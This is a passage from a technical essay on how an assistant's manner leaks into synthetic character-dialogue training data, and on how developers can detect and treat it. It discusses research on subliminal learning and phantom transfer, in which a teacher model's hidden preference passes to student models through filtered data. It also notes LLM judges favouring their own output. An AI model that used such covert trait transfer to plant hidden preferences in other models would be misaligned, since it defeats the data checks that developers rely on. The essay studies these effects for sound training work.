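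Dialogue can also carry a hidden trait in more ways than a list of numbers can. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher model that prefers, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and filters remove any answer that hints at this preference. The preference can still pass to student models from other model families. Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work that attributes this to subtle traces in the wording, which people and LLM judges can often find by reading the data. A filter that searches dialogue for assistant phrases could likewise leave enough of the assistant's manner for another company's student model to learn.

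The training method also affects how much a student model picks up from its teacher. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number sequences from a copy of itself that favoured cats. When they updated all the weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time. When they trained only the smallest possible adapter, a few extra weights added to the frozen model, the figure was 87 per cent. With 500,000 sequences, updating all the weights also produced strong transfer. A light fine-tune can therefore still pass on the teacher's habits, and a larger data set from the same teacher can make the problem worse.

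### A partner who is too easy

The other speaker in a dialogue can also affect a character model, even if the model never learns to write that speaker's lines. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy talked to. One simulator was an aligned Qwen model prompted to act as a human user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. LLM judges scored each conversation, and those scores were the reward.

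The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks with pairs of these assistants. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the original assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with the human-trained simulator won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the assistant trained with the prompted simulator. Participants often found the latter stiff and thought it used too many bullet points.

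The two assistants scored almost the same with the prompted simulator, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. With the human-trained simulator, which holds back information and can be ambiguous, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. Giving the prompted simulator a personality, such as impatience, produced a better assistant, but neither that nor using a larger model closed the gap. On a benchmark built from real conversations, the second-largest difference between the two assistants was 11.8 points, on role-playing requests.

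This shows that an unrealistic partner can leave a model badly prepared for real people. It is not evidence that courtesy passes from one speaker to another, because none of these assistants imitated its partner's lines. A model trained on a villain's dialogue with only cooperative players may respond poorly when a real player changes the subject or calls the villain's bluff. But this is a guess, because supervised fine-tuning on finished dialogue works differently from reinforcement learning in live conversation.

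### What could weaken the effect

Mixing in clean dialogue is the most obvious remedy, and its likely effect can be estimated from the loss function. Suppose a developer adds an equal number of replies to the same kinds of prompt, and villains concede in only 10 per cent of the new replies. The average falls to 40 per cent, and sampling at temperature 0.7 lowers it to about 36. But if the two sources differ recognisably, perhaps because they use different prompt templates, the model can learn both patterns and switch between them.

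A character model can also pick up an assistant's voice from general training data. *A Multi-Task Role-Playing Agent Capable of Imitating Character Linguistic Styles* (2024) mixed its character data with seven data sets of general tasks. This is a reasonable way to keep a model capable, but the general answers may well be in an assistant's voice, and an editor who finds that voice in the finished characters could wrongly blame the generator.

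A strong profile may also help by steering the model towards a different way of speaking. Subliminal learning depends heavily on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. In one version, the student named the wolf 97.9 per cent of the time with that prompt and 0.9 per cent of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. (Feng and colleagues dispute the paper's title claim that subliminal learning is a by-product of adapters, but not this result.) So a habit learned under one character's profile might fade under another's.

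However, character prompts often share fixed wording, and Nief and colleagues traced the effect to text that appears both in training and in use. In *OpenCharacter*, every prompt ended with the same instruction to be helpful and harmless, so the model could learn to associate a habit with that sentence and show it with every new character. A profile in the prompt may also have less effect than a manner learned in training. The safe-role researchers found that prompting LRC-4B with the polite man's profile lowered its average rate of harmful answers from 37.2 to 33.0 per cent, while training it on his answers lowered the rate to 18.8 per cent.

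Developers can also train a character model further on preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt with one marked better. This works against the assistant's voice only if the choices do. Feng and colleagues describe a method that selects pairs from an existing data set by how much a system prompt $s$, such as "You really love owls", raises a teacher's relative preference for the better reply:

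$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the better and worse replies. Training on the pairs with the highest $w$ can give a student the teacher's preference, although the teacher wrote none of the replies. Teacher and student were the same model, and the pairs were selected deliberately. Still, a developer who lets an aligned model choose the better of two portrayals of a villain might end up with the more considerate one.

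Many students already have an assistant's habits, which is the hardest complication. Further training can weaken those habits. Suh and colleagues' human-trained simulator started as an aligned Qwen model and learned to withhold information, and Shimabucoro and colleagues found that five of their six students became more toxic after training on answers to harmless instructions. But aligned students may resist a new character. In the safe-role study, they generally gained less than the base models, and one, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, became less consistent on the personality test.

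KuaiRP's character model started from Qwen3, which was already aligned, and learned from Claude's dialogue. If it played a moneylender and offered a fisherman another month to repay, the kindness could have come from Qwen3's earlier alignment or from Claude's dialogue. Training the base version of Qwen3 on the same dialogue would help separate the two influences.

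## How can out-of-character assistant phrasing be detected?

A text search will find the assistant's stock phrases in a character's lines, but it will miss a merciless moneylender who gives in with "Fine. A month", because that line contains none of the assistant's wording. Catching it requires information about who is speaking and what the other person asked for. Developers can use phrase lists, word counts, LLM judges or readings of a model's internal state. Most of these methods come from work with other aims, and none seems to have published error rates on contaminated character dialogue.

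### Phrase lists and refusals

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, lists "As an AI language model" and "Certainly!" among the common signs of too much preference training in early chat models. Companies remove such phrases from training data when they shape a chat model's personality. Searching for these phrases also works on character dialogue, and *RoleLLM* had a rule of this kind.

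A list catches only the phrases that somebody thought to put on it. *Unmasking the Imposters* (2024) used language models to write tweets, then deleted any that contained chatbot phrases such as "is there anything else I can help you with". It also examined 50 random samples from each data set and found hashtags such as #aichatbot in otherwise coherent tweets, which few people would have thought to list in advance. A developer who changes generators should therefore read a random sample of the new dialogue before relying on the old list.

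Searching for long phrases produces fewer false positives than searching for short ones. "As an AI language model" will rarely flag an in-character line unless the character is a robot, but "Certainly" will flag many in-character lines, such as a butler's. Phrase lists catch the assistant's fixed phrases but miss most of its register and conduct.

Refusals are also easy to find, at least when they sound like an assistant's. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compared an LLM judge with a human annotator and reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

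$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They agreed on 98 per cent of items when detecting refusals, which gives a kappa of 0.96, but on only 72 per cent when judging the quality of answers to questions about a role, which gives a kappa of 0.44. Chance agreement is about 50 per cent in both cases, so the second task was harder. However, the comparison used only 50 items for each task and a single annotator, who was also one of the researchers.

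A refusal can also take on the character's style. Lambert shows how versions of Llama 3.1 8B that researchers had fine-tuned to have different personalities answer a question about where to buy steroids. The original model answers, "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version jokes about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger and recommends legal supplements, while the poetic version talks about rivers that carve stone through patience. Lambert counts all of them as refusals, but a phrase list would probably catch only the first. If a drug dealer in a crime story gave the sarcastic answer, the tone would suit the character, but he would still be acting like an assistant.

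### Counting against human writing

A computer can also build the list, by looking for words and phrases that a model uses far more often than people do. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, calculate for each pattern $p$ the ratio

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

where $f$ is the pattern's frequency in each kind of text. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from creative-writing prompts on Reddit. The human frequencies came from a general word-frequency list for single words, and from Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books for sequences of two or three words.

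Gemma 3 12B used the name Elara 85,513 times as often as people do, and "stammered" 2,043 times as often. The sequence "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common as in human text. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common in some models as in human text. Lists of overused words and phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families, so a list for Gemma would be a poor guide to dialogue by Claude.

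This method finds phrases that nobody thought to look for. But the phrases with the highest ratios are clichés of fiction, and none of those above sounds like an assistant. A high ratio also doesn't indicate whether a word suits a particular speaker. A stammer, for example, may well suit a frightened witness. Paech and colleagues let users exclude words from the automatic list and recommend that a person review the list before use.

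Their counting method would need some changes for dialogue. It drops very common words before counting sequences, which makes sense for "heart hammered ribs" but removes much of what makes an assistant recognisable. "I understand this is a difficult time" becomes something like "understand difficult time", and "How can I help you?" may leave only "help", which isn't a sequence. The human text also mixes narration with speech. A developer looking for assistant voice would do better to keep the common words and compare dialogue with dialogue.

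A second test compares characters within the data set. Suppose "I understand" is far more common in the generated dialogue than in human dialogue. If merciless characters say it as often as gentle ones, the phrase probably comes from the generator, because the characters' profiles should have produced a difference. If only the gentle characters say it often, it may be part of how they talk. Neither test can settle whether an individual line is contaminated, but together they help an editor choose which lines to check.

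*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) used simpler counts to clean synthetic data for training assistants. One filter removed texts whose five-word sequences were too common in the collection or repeated within the text. At the same threshold, it discarded many conversations about helping users but few summaries. Another filter matched the lengths of synthetic texts to those of human ones, which cut the average helpful answer from 227 tokens to 180. Together, all the cleaning steps removed about half of the raw candidates. In role-play data, a length filter could catch some explanations that no character asked for, since they make lines longer, but it would also remove lines from characters who are meant to be long-winded, such as a pompous professor.

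Counting detects fixed phrases and part of the assistant's register, but the moneylender's "Fine. A month" would pass all of these tests because its three words are ordinary.

### Giving a judge the profile

An LLM judge can take the character into account. In *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a judge compares a model's version of a scene with the original dialogue from the novel. The judge also receives the character profiles, the scenario and a summary of the plot. It assesses four aspects of the scene in separate requests and lists each flaw with a severity from 1 to 5.

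The most relevant item is under anthropomorphism, the aspect that covers how human the characters seem. A character loses points for behaving like an AI assistant, such as by lecturing, talking too long, helping too readily or being "submissive or easily persuaded", unless the character's personality calls for it. The item covers conduct as well as phrasing, since a character can speak curtly and still be too easily persuaded. Neighbouring items penalise characters who have no goals of their own, or who speak all their feelings aloud instead of using subtext. The judge in *EvolvingWorld* has a similar list.

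The published scores don't separate assistant phrasing from other flaws, such as a character changing personality halfway through a scene. But the judge also comments on each flaw and names its type, so a developer could ignore the total and use the rubric to collect suspect lines.

In one published critique, GPT-4o faults Claude 3.5 Sonnet's version of a scene from *Pride and Prejudice* because Mr Bennet has lost his biting sarcasm and speaks to Elizabeth with unusual tenderness, and because Elizabeth explains her feelings for Mr Darcy too openly. Checking the scene against a phrase list would not have caught the change in Mr Bennet. However, GPT-4o had Austen's original conversation for comparison, which isn't possible with an invented character.

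To test the judges, three people each scored seven models on 20 scenes, for 60 scenes in total. Wang and colleagues then compared which models the people and the judges preferred. BLEU and ROUGE-L in the table are older measures of wording shared with the original dialogue.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without the original dialogue | 77.2% |
| BLEU | 75.3% |
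| ROUGE-L | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o without the list of flaws | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o without the original dialogue | 64.3% |

Counting words shared with the original worked better than using GPT-4o as a judge, but it doesn't work for synthetic dialogue about new characters, which has no original. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, did almost as well without the original, so it is more promising for checking such dialogue. Both models are older, and a current one may do better. Human raters gave each model one overall score per scene, so the table shows agreement about acting in general, not about which lines sound like an assistant.

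### Can a judge hear its own accent?

Judges are usually aligned models themselves, so they may fail to flag an assistant's manner because it is normal for them. The CoSER results give some reason to worry. People gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 6.2 out of 10 and GPT-4o 5.0, but GPT-4o as judge ranked itself first among all the models, with 59.95 points to Claude's 57.22. Wang and colleagues think the judge probably favours its own output.

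On anthropomorphism, GPT-4o scored itself only 0.4 points higher than Claude and ranked itself behind four other models. Its lead over Claude came mostly from the other three aspects, where it scored itself between 3.1 and 4.1 points higher. A judge model may be less lenient toward its own habits when the instructions name them. But the human raters didn't score anthropomorphism separately, so nobody can check whether GPT-4o's score for itself was accurate.

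To test a judge, a developer could have a writer take a few hundred clean lines, add an unnecessary hedge to some and an unmotivated concession to others, and count how many of the changes the judge reports. This would also show whether the judge detects the concessions as easily as the hedges.

Models may also not recognise a character's voice well enough to judge it. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave people and LLM judges dialogue from novels, scripts and videos and asked who was speaking. People were right 90.8 per cent of the time, and the models did worse. Zhou and colleagues argue that a judge that can't identify the speaker has no sound basis for rating the performance.

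The same task could help find generic dialogue. If readers can't match unlabelled lines to the characters who speak them, as would happen with most of GPT-4o's lines in the Emond's Field scene, the characters probably share one voice, though that voice might just be dull rather than an assistant's. *PsyMem* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge whether a human wrote a role-play dialogue. This is less useful here because humans can also write out-of-character dialogue, such as lines that make a moneylender far too kind.

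### One sentence at a time

One soft sentence can disappear in a reply that is otherwise harsh enough. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, therefore have GPT-4o score each sentence from 1 to 5 on a personality trait. For a reply of $n$ sentences with scores $s_i$, they calculate

$$\text{ACC}_{\text{atom}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(s_i = s_{\text{target}}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{IC}_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \frac{2\,\text{SD}(s)}{\max - \min}$$

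The first metric is the share of sentences that score in the range that fits the persona, which is below 2.33 for a disagreeable person. The second measures how consistent the sentences are with each other, using the standard deviation of their scores and the ends of the scale.

Suppose the moneylender speaks five sentences. Four score 1 for agreeableness, and "I understand how hard this must be" scores 5. The average is 1.8, so a judge who gave the whole reply that score would call it disagreeable and let it pass. Sentence by sentence, accuracy is 0.8 and consistency is only

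$$1 - \frac{2 \times 1.6}{5 - 1} = 0.2$$

The low consistency shows that something is wrong, and the individual scores show which sentence to read.

To check GPT-4o's scores, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences and chose the one in each pair that showed more of a trait. Their rankings matched GPT-4o's fairly well, with a Kendall's tau (which runs from -1 to 1) of 0.72 for agreeableness and between 0.67 and 0.76 across the five traits. The test left out pairs of sentences that GPT-4o had scored equally.

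Shin and colleagues used the method on models playing a persona, not on training data. When GPT-4o played an agreeable person, 97 per cent of its scorable sentences in interviews and 99 per cent in social media posts were agreeable enough. When it played a disagreeable person, 81 per cent were disagreeable enough in interviews, but only 47 per cent in posts. An interview question about personality cues the model to stay in character, whereas a post allows a more pleasant tone. GPT-4o scored its own writing, so any bias towards its own style could have affected these figures.

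Agreeableness is only a proxy for the assistant's voice. A lecture on the history of moneylending might score in the middle of the scale and still sound like an assistant. Scoring sentences separately can also lose context, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge.

### What did he actually do?

Conduct is easier to detect if the judge reports the action before anyone asks whether it suits the character. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this with models playing economic games. A smaller model extracts the decision from each answer, such as how many dollars the player shared or whether it cooperated, without having to judge how generous the answer sounds.

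The same approach could work for dialogue, although the study didn't try it. For each exchange, the judge would record what the other person wanted, whether the character granted it, and what the character got in return. "Fine. A month" and "I understand this is a difficult time, take another month" would have the same entry, because in both the character grants the extension and gets nothing in return. A second step would compare the entry with the character's profile. This would also flag Claude's Maeve, despite her harsh tone.

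This method would miss phrasing that is out of character only in register, so a developer would still need one of the other methods. It would also need enough of the scene to show why a character acts as he does. For example, a moneylender who grants a fisherman a month to repay in his tenth line may have accepted the fisherman's boat as security in his fourth.

### Reading the activations

Developers can also look for the assistant in a model's internal state instead of the words. Persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are activation directions for personality traits. As Lambert explains it, the method starts from a description of the trait, which in this case might be "reassures people and gives way like a customer service assistant". A strong model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. Another model answers under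 both, and the vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the averages:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\ell}^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\ell}^{\,\text{without}}$$

Each term on the right is the model's internal state, averaged first over the tokens of an answer and then over all the answers with or without the trait. To score a new line, a developer runs it through the model and projects the model's average state onto the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses such projections alongside ratings by an LLM judge. The developer doesn't need the generator's weights, because an open model can process dialogue that a closed one wrote.

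For screening training data, Lambert describes a score called the projection difference, which measures how far an example departs from the model's existing behaviour along the trait. For a prompt $x$ and an example reply $y$, it can take the form

$$\Delta(x,y) = \big(\mathbf{a}_{\ell}(x,y) - \mathbf{a}_{\ell}(x,\hat{y})\big)\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}_{\ell}}{\lVert \mathbf{v}_{\ell}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{a}_{\ell}(x,y)$ is the model's state averaged over the tokens of reply $y$, and $\hat{y}$ is the reply the model would have given before fine-tuning. A high score suggests that training on the example will push the model towards the trait. According to Lambert, this catches examples that ordinary LLM filters miss, though the book gives no figures for how many.

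The projection difference can miss assistant phrasing in character data when the student is already an aligned model, because the student's own reply as the moneylender may be as sympathetic as the contaminated example. Suppose both project to 6 on the assistant vector. The difference is 0, so the example looks harmless, while a clean reply that projects to 1 scores -5 and stands out as unusual. The difference correctly measures what training will change, but the developer wanted to know which lines sound like an assistant. For an aligned student, the plain projection is a better measure, as is a difference calculated against a reply known to be in character.

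Like a phrase list, the projection has trouble with courteous characters, since a butler's lines will score high, so it needs a target for each character. Lambert describes one possible basis for this, a set of ten vectors for the poles of five personality dimensions. One dimension runs from compassionate to self-interested. A developer could estimate the moneylender's place on it from the profile and flag lines that fall too far towards compassion. The published tests of these vectors cover steering a model's personality, so nobody knows how well they would sort lines of dialogue.

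*The Assistant Axis* offers another starting point. It separates answers that fully take on a role from those that only somewhat do, and calculates a vector for each group with at least ten answers. A robot character could then have a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector, and lines close to the second would be worth checking. This separation is better at finding lines where a character loses its identity than lines where it is kinder than it should be.

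Persona vectors can also help predict out-of-character phrasing before the generator writes anything. Lambert reports that the model's state at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the next reply will show a trait. With an open generator, a developer could use this to find the scenes and questions that tend to bring out the assistant's voice.

No known published work uses persona vectors to screen role-play data for assistant voice. The closest is *Persona-Pruner* (2026), which selects the general instructions that most change a model's internal state when it takes on a persona, then rewrites the answers in that persona's voice. It does this to find which parts of the model can be removed without harming the character, and it doesn't check whether the rewritten answers still sound like an assistant.

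Activations could in principle reveal all three layers of the assistant's voice, but a single score would mix them together. An editor would still have to read the line to find out whether the character had hedged or given in.

### More false alarms than finds

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if contamination is uncommon. Suppose 5 per cent of the lines in a 100,000-line data set are contaminated, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean lines. It would flag 4,000 contaminated lines and 4,750 clean ones. The detection rates are invented, but would be respectable for a detector that has to interpret character.

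| | Contaminated | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 4,750 | 8,750 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 90,250 | 91,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Only 46 per cent of the flagged lines are contaminated. In general, if $b$ is the share of contaminated lines, $c$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f}$$

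With the same detector, the share of flags that are right rises to 80 per cent if 20 per cent of the lines are contaminated, and falls to 14 per cent if 1 per cent are. At 5 per cent contamination, the detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.5 per cent for nine flags in ten to be right. These numbers should be the starting point for the separate decision of whether to delete, rewrite or keep the flagged lines.

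A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first but independent errors, it would keep 3,200 of the contaminated lines among the 8,750 flagged and about 238 of the clean ones. About 93 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would have missed 1,800 contaminated lines. Two detectors that both react to courtesy don't make independent errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Combining a count of stock phrases with a record of what the character conceded should work better than using two similar models for the same check.

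A detector that is unreliable for single lines can still compare whole data sets. If $q$ is the share of lines it flags, the share that is really contaminated is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

For the data set above, $q$ is 8.75 per cent, which gives the original contamination rate of 5 per cent. If dialogue from another generator had a flag rate of 12.5 per cent, its contamination rate would be 10 per cent. This calculation only works if the error rates are known and are the same for both generators, so somebody has to label a random sample from each by hand. The samples have to be fairly large, because if 10 lines in a sample of 200 are contaminated, the estimate is 5 per cent but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent.

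Most false alarms would fall on lines by polite characters, although the calculations so far spread them evenly over all clean lines. Suppose 10,000 of the 95,000 clean lines belong to polite characters such as butlers, nurses and diplomats. The detector could flag 4,000 of these and 750 of the other 85,000, and its overall false-alarm rate would still be 5 per cent. A developer who deleted every flagged line would then lose 40 per cent of the polite characters' clean lines and less than 1 per cent of the rest.

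Polite characters can also hide real contamination. A hotel manager's profile might specify that she is always gracious and never gives a refund. If she replies, "I'm so sorry, I do understand how disappointing this is. The answer is still no", she uses an assistant's phrases but stays in character. If she ends the same apology with "I'll refund you tonight", her tone still suits her, but she has given in. A phrase list would treat the two replies alike, and their agreeableness scores might differ little. A detector would need her profile to identify the refund as out of character.

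## Should contaminated dialogue be deleted, rewritten or used as a negative example?

The right treatment depends on what is wrong with a line and how sure the developer is. Deletion takes little work, but it removes some kinds of character at much higher rates than others. Rewriting can fix the wording of a moneylender who grants a debtor an extra month, but the published method preserves the meaning of each line, so he would still grant it. Training a model against bad lines can discourage it from granting the month, but this does the most harm when the detector has flagged a good line. Nobody seems to have compared these treatments on dialogue contaminated by an assistant's voice, so the evidence comes from projects with related aims.

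### The price of deletion

Suppose a detector flags 5 per cent of lines, the flags fall independently, and every dialogue has 20 lines. The share of dialogues with at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A developer who deletes every dialogue containing a contaminated line loses 64 per cent of the dialogues to remove 5 per cent of the lines. The detector in the last section's example flagged 8.75 per cent of lines. Deleting every dialogue with a flagged line would remove 84 per cent of the dialogues, and about 27 per cent of those deleted would contain no contaminated line.

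Under these assumptions, deleting whole dialogues instead of only the flagged lines removes more data without reducing the share of remaining lines that are contaminated, which is about 1.1 per cent either way.

In real data, flagged lines probably cluster, since a character who has started to soften may well continue. If dialogues were 20 lines long and each affected dialogue had ten flagged lines, a 5 per cent flag rate would affect only 10 per cent of dialogues. A developer should therefore count the affected dialogues before choosing a rule.

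Deleting every dialogue that contains a flagged line removes a larger share of long dialogues than short ones. KuaiRP's developers spread their dialogues evenly over five lengths, from 5 to 25 turns, to repair a weakness in long chats. If the character speaks once per turn and 5 per cent of the character's lines are flagged, deletion would remove 23 per cent of the shortest group and 72 per cent of the longest. The average length would fall from 15 turns to 12.5, which would undo part of the repair.

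Deleting only the flagged line keeps more data but damages the scene. If the moneylender's "Fine. A month" disappears, the fisherman's thanks no longer make sense. Cutting the dialogue off just before the first flag avoids this and keeps an average of 12.2 lines out of 20 in the first example. But the data would then contain many openings and few endings, and a moneylender may not show how merciless he is until the end.

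Another option is to keep the line in the dialogue but exclude it from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for tokens in a flagged line and 1 for all others. The model reads the flagged line as context but doesn't learn to write it, and it still trains on the other 95 per cent of the lines. The drawback is that these include later lines, in which the character has already given in.

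Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Character Training* that an assistant-like answer can influence the one after it. They trained three small open models to adopt personas such as "sarcastic" or "remorseful". They then had each original model answer a question and asked its persona-trained version to say more. Models trained only on preference pairs often returned to the ordinary assistant's manner. A classifier recognised their intended persona with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.66 to 0.84. Further training on the models' descriptions of their own character and on conversations with themselves raised this to 0.86 to 0.95.

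That test measured models in use, not the effect of excluding lines from training. Still, it suggests that a stray hedge can stay in the context if it is left out of the loss, while a concession that changes the rest of the scene is a good place to cut the dialogue off.

### Which characters disappear first?

If the detector isn't given the character profiles, deletion removes polite characters far more often than others. In the last section's example, the detector wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the clean lines by butlers, nurses and diplomats. If one flagged line is enough to delete a whole dialogue, a butler with ten clean lines would have a 0.6 per cent chance of being kept, compared with about 92 per cent for any other kind of character with ten clean lines.

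A detector given the character profiles would not flag the butler, but it would flag villains whom the generator played badly. If the generator softened a quarter of a villain's lines and the detector caught them all, only 5.6 per cent of dialogues with ten lines by the villain would survive. Many of those may be scenes in which nobody asks him for anything. Villains were already rare in CoSER, so a data set with a similar mix could end up with almost none. Counting the surviving dialogues for each type of character would reveal this loss.

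The developer can generate more dialogue to replace what is missing, but how much it must generate depends on when it checks the replies. If a villain holds firm in 30 per cent of his replies, he will hold firm ten times in a row in about one dialogue out of 170,000. If the developer checks each reply as the generator writes it and retries when the villain gives in, ten firm replies take about 33 attempts.

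### Deleting the trait instead of the line

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes reverse profile filtering, which changes the profile and not the dialogue. For each dialogue, the pipeline compares every profile item with the character's replies and deletes items that no reply reflects. The developers consider such items noise, because training on profile traits that never appear in the replies may teach a model to ignore profiles.

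The reported gain is small. For the 8B model, character consistency in the game's own setting was 90.92 with the filter and 89.20 without it. For the 4B model, it was 86.78 with the filter and 86.48 without it. The standard deviations over five runs ranged from 1.45 to 3.80, so these differences could easily be chance. Memory consistency, which measures whether a character keeps to facts from earlier in the chat, was lower with the filter for both models (75.00 against 78.75 for the 8B model, and 56.25 against 70.00 for the 4B model), but those scores varied even more across runs.

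The filter could also remove harsh traits that a polite generator failed to portray. Suppose the moneylender's profile calls him curt and merciless, and Claude has him grant an extension by saying "Fine. A month." The reply is curt, but nothing he says reflects "merciless", so the filter deletes that trait. The example then no longer counts as contaminated, because the profile fits the dialogue. This is an inference from how the filter works, since the developers publish no list of the traits it removed.

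The benefit of deletion is that the model would no longer learn that "merciless" describes a man who gives people more time. If other dialogues showed real mercilessness, the word would appear only with those, and its meaning would become clearer. But if Claude rarely played the trait, the word would almost vanish from the training data, and the character model would have to rely on what Qwen3 had already learned about merciless people. Developers could check for this by comparing how often the filter removes dialogues with harsh traits and dialogues with pleasant ones.

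### Rewriting the wording

Rewriting keeps the scene and changes how the character speaks. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite neutral sentences in a particular character's style. The work covers Chinese dialogue for eight characters, including Sheldon Cooper and the Monkey King.

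Zhu built the training pairs by having an LLM rewrite lines in a character's style as plain sentences. The small model then learned to turn the plain sentences back into the stylised lines. This limits contamination because the LLM wrote the small model's inputs rather than its target outputs. The protection is incomplete because some of the stylised lines were also synthetic.

The model also receives a description of the character's style: favourite words and punctuation, labels such as "proud" or "playful", and six measurements of sentence structure, such as the share of questions and commands. It writes a short plan before the sentence. After supervised fine-tuning, a second stage trains it to prefer a stylised line to a bland one.

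| Method | Meaning kept | Closeness to the character's style | Style score, counting only faithful rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.878 | 0.730 | 0.632 |
| Full method without the second stage | 0.897 | 0.656 | 0.610 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.883 | 0.580 | 0.537 |
| GLM-4.7 with a prompt | 0.614 | 0.958 | 0.194 |

These are averages over 150 test sentences. In the last column, a rewrite gets no credit for style if its similarity to the neutral sentence is 0.75 or lower. The full method did best on that measure, but the classifier that scored style was trained on the same stylised lines as the model. The five human raters gave the full method 2.83 out of 5 for naturalness, above ordinary fine-tuning (2.60) but below GLM-4.7 (3.02).

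The main limitation of rewriting contaminated dialogue is that a good rewrite must keep the meaning. Changing the moneylender's sympathetic speech to "Fine. A month" would count as a success, but having him refuse would count as a mistake.

The method may also work poorly on the lines that most need changing. Zhu reports that when a neutral sentence is far from what a character usually talks about, the model tends to leave it almost unchanged. This would likely apply to a balanced explanation spoken by a pirate. The data pipeline also filtered out violent and hateful lines, so the model had few threats to learn from, although its style labels include "sadistic" and "evil".

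One of Zhu's examples suggests that an aligned model can put the assistant's voice back while rewriting. GLM-4.7 had to rewrite a neutral message in the voice of a cute anime girl. The message mentioned an earthquake and expressed hope that nobody had been frightened. GLM-4.7 added that she was a little worried and that anyone who was scared could come and chat, and an LLM judge gave the rewrite full marks for persona. This is only one example, and the offer to chat may suit such a sweet character, but the same offer from the moneylender would be contamination. *OpenCharacter* also got worse results from rewriting an assistant's answers than from writing new ones, though its experiment didn't isolate the cause.

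### How a negative example works

Supervised fine-tuning can only raise the probability of the lines it is given. Preference training can also push a line down. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the studies here use, takes a prompt $x$, a better reply $y^+$ and a worse reply $y^-$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

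Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. Each fraction is a reply's current probability divided by its original probability. The loss falls when the better reply's fraction rises relative to the worse reply's.

A developer can choose pairs that target a particular fault. If the moneylender's better reply is "Thursday. Or I take the boat" and the worse one is "Fine. A month", both are curt, so the main difference is whether he gives in. If the better reply is "Fine. A month" and the worse one is a courteous speech that grants the same month, the model learns about register instead.

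The loss depends only on how the better reply's probability changes relative to the worse reply's, so training can make both less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the refusal and cuts that of the concession to a tenth. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.62. Zhu saw the better replies lose probability throughout the second stage because they shared so many words with the worse ones. Maiya and colleagues guarded against this by adding a small term to the loss that directly rewards the better reply.

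Any opening that the two replies share cancels out of the DPO formula. Zhu used this to concentrate training on the final sentence, by giving both replies the same written plan. But if the moneylender begins both replies with "I understand this is a difficult time", DPO does nothing to discourage him from saying it.

### Rejecting the default voice

Writing pairs by hand is expensive, so Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning*, had the model write both replies in each pair. It wrote the better reply with the character profile in its prompt and the worse reply with an empty profile. The researchers expected the model to use its default voice when it had no profile, which would make that voice the rejected answer. The model also asked and answered five questions about the character and the conversation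 before it replied. The researchers generated new pairs after each round of training.

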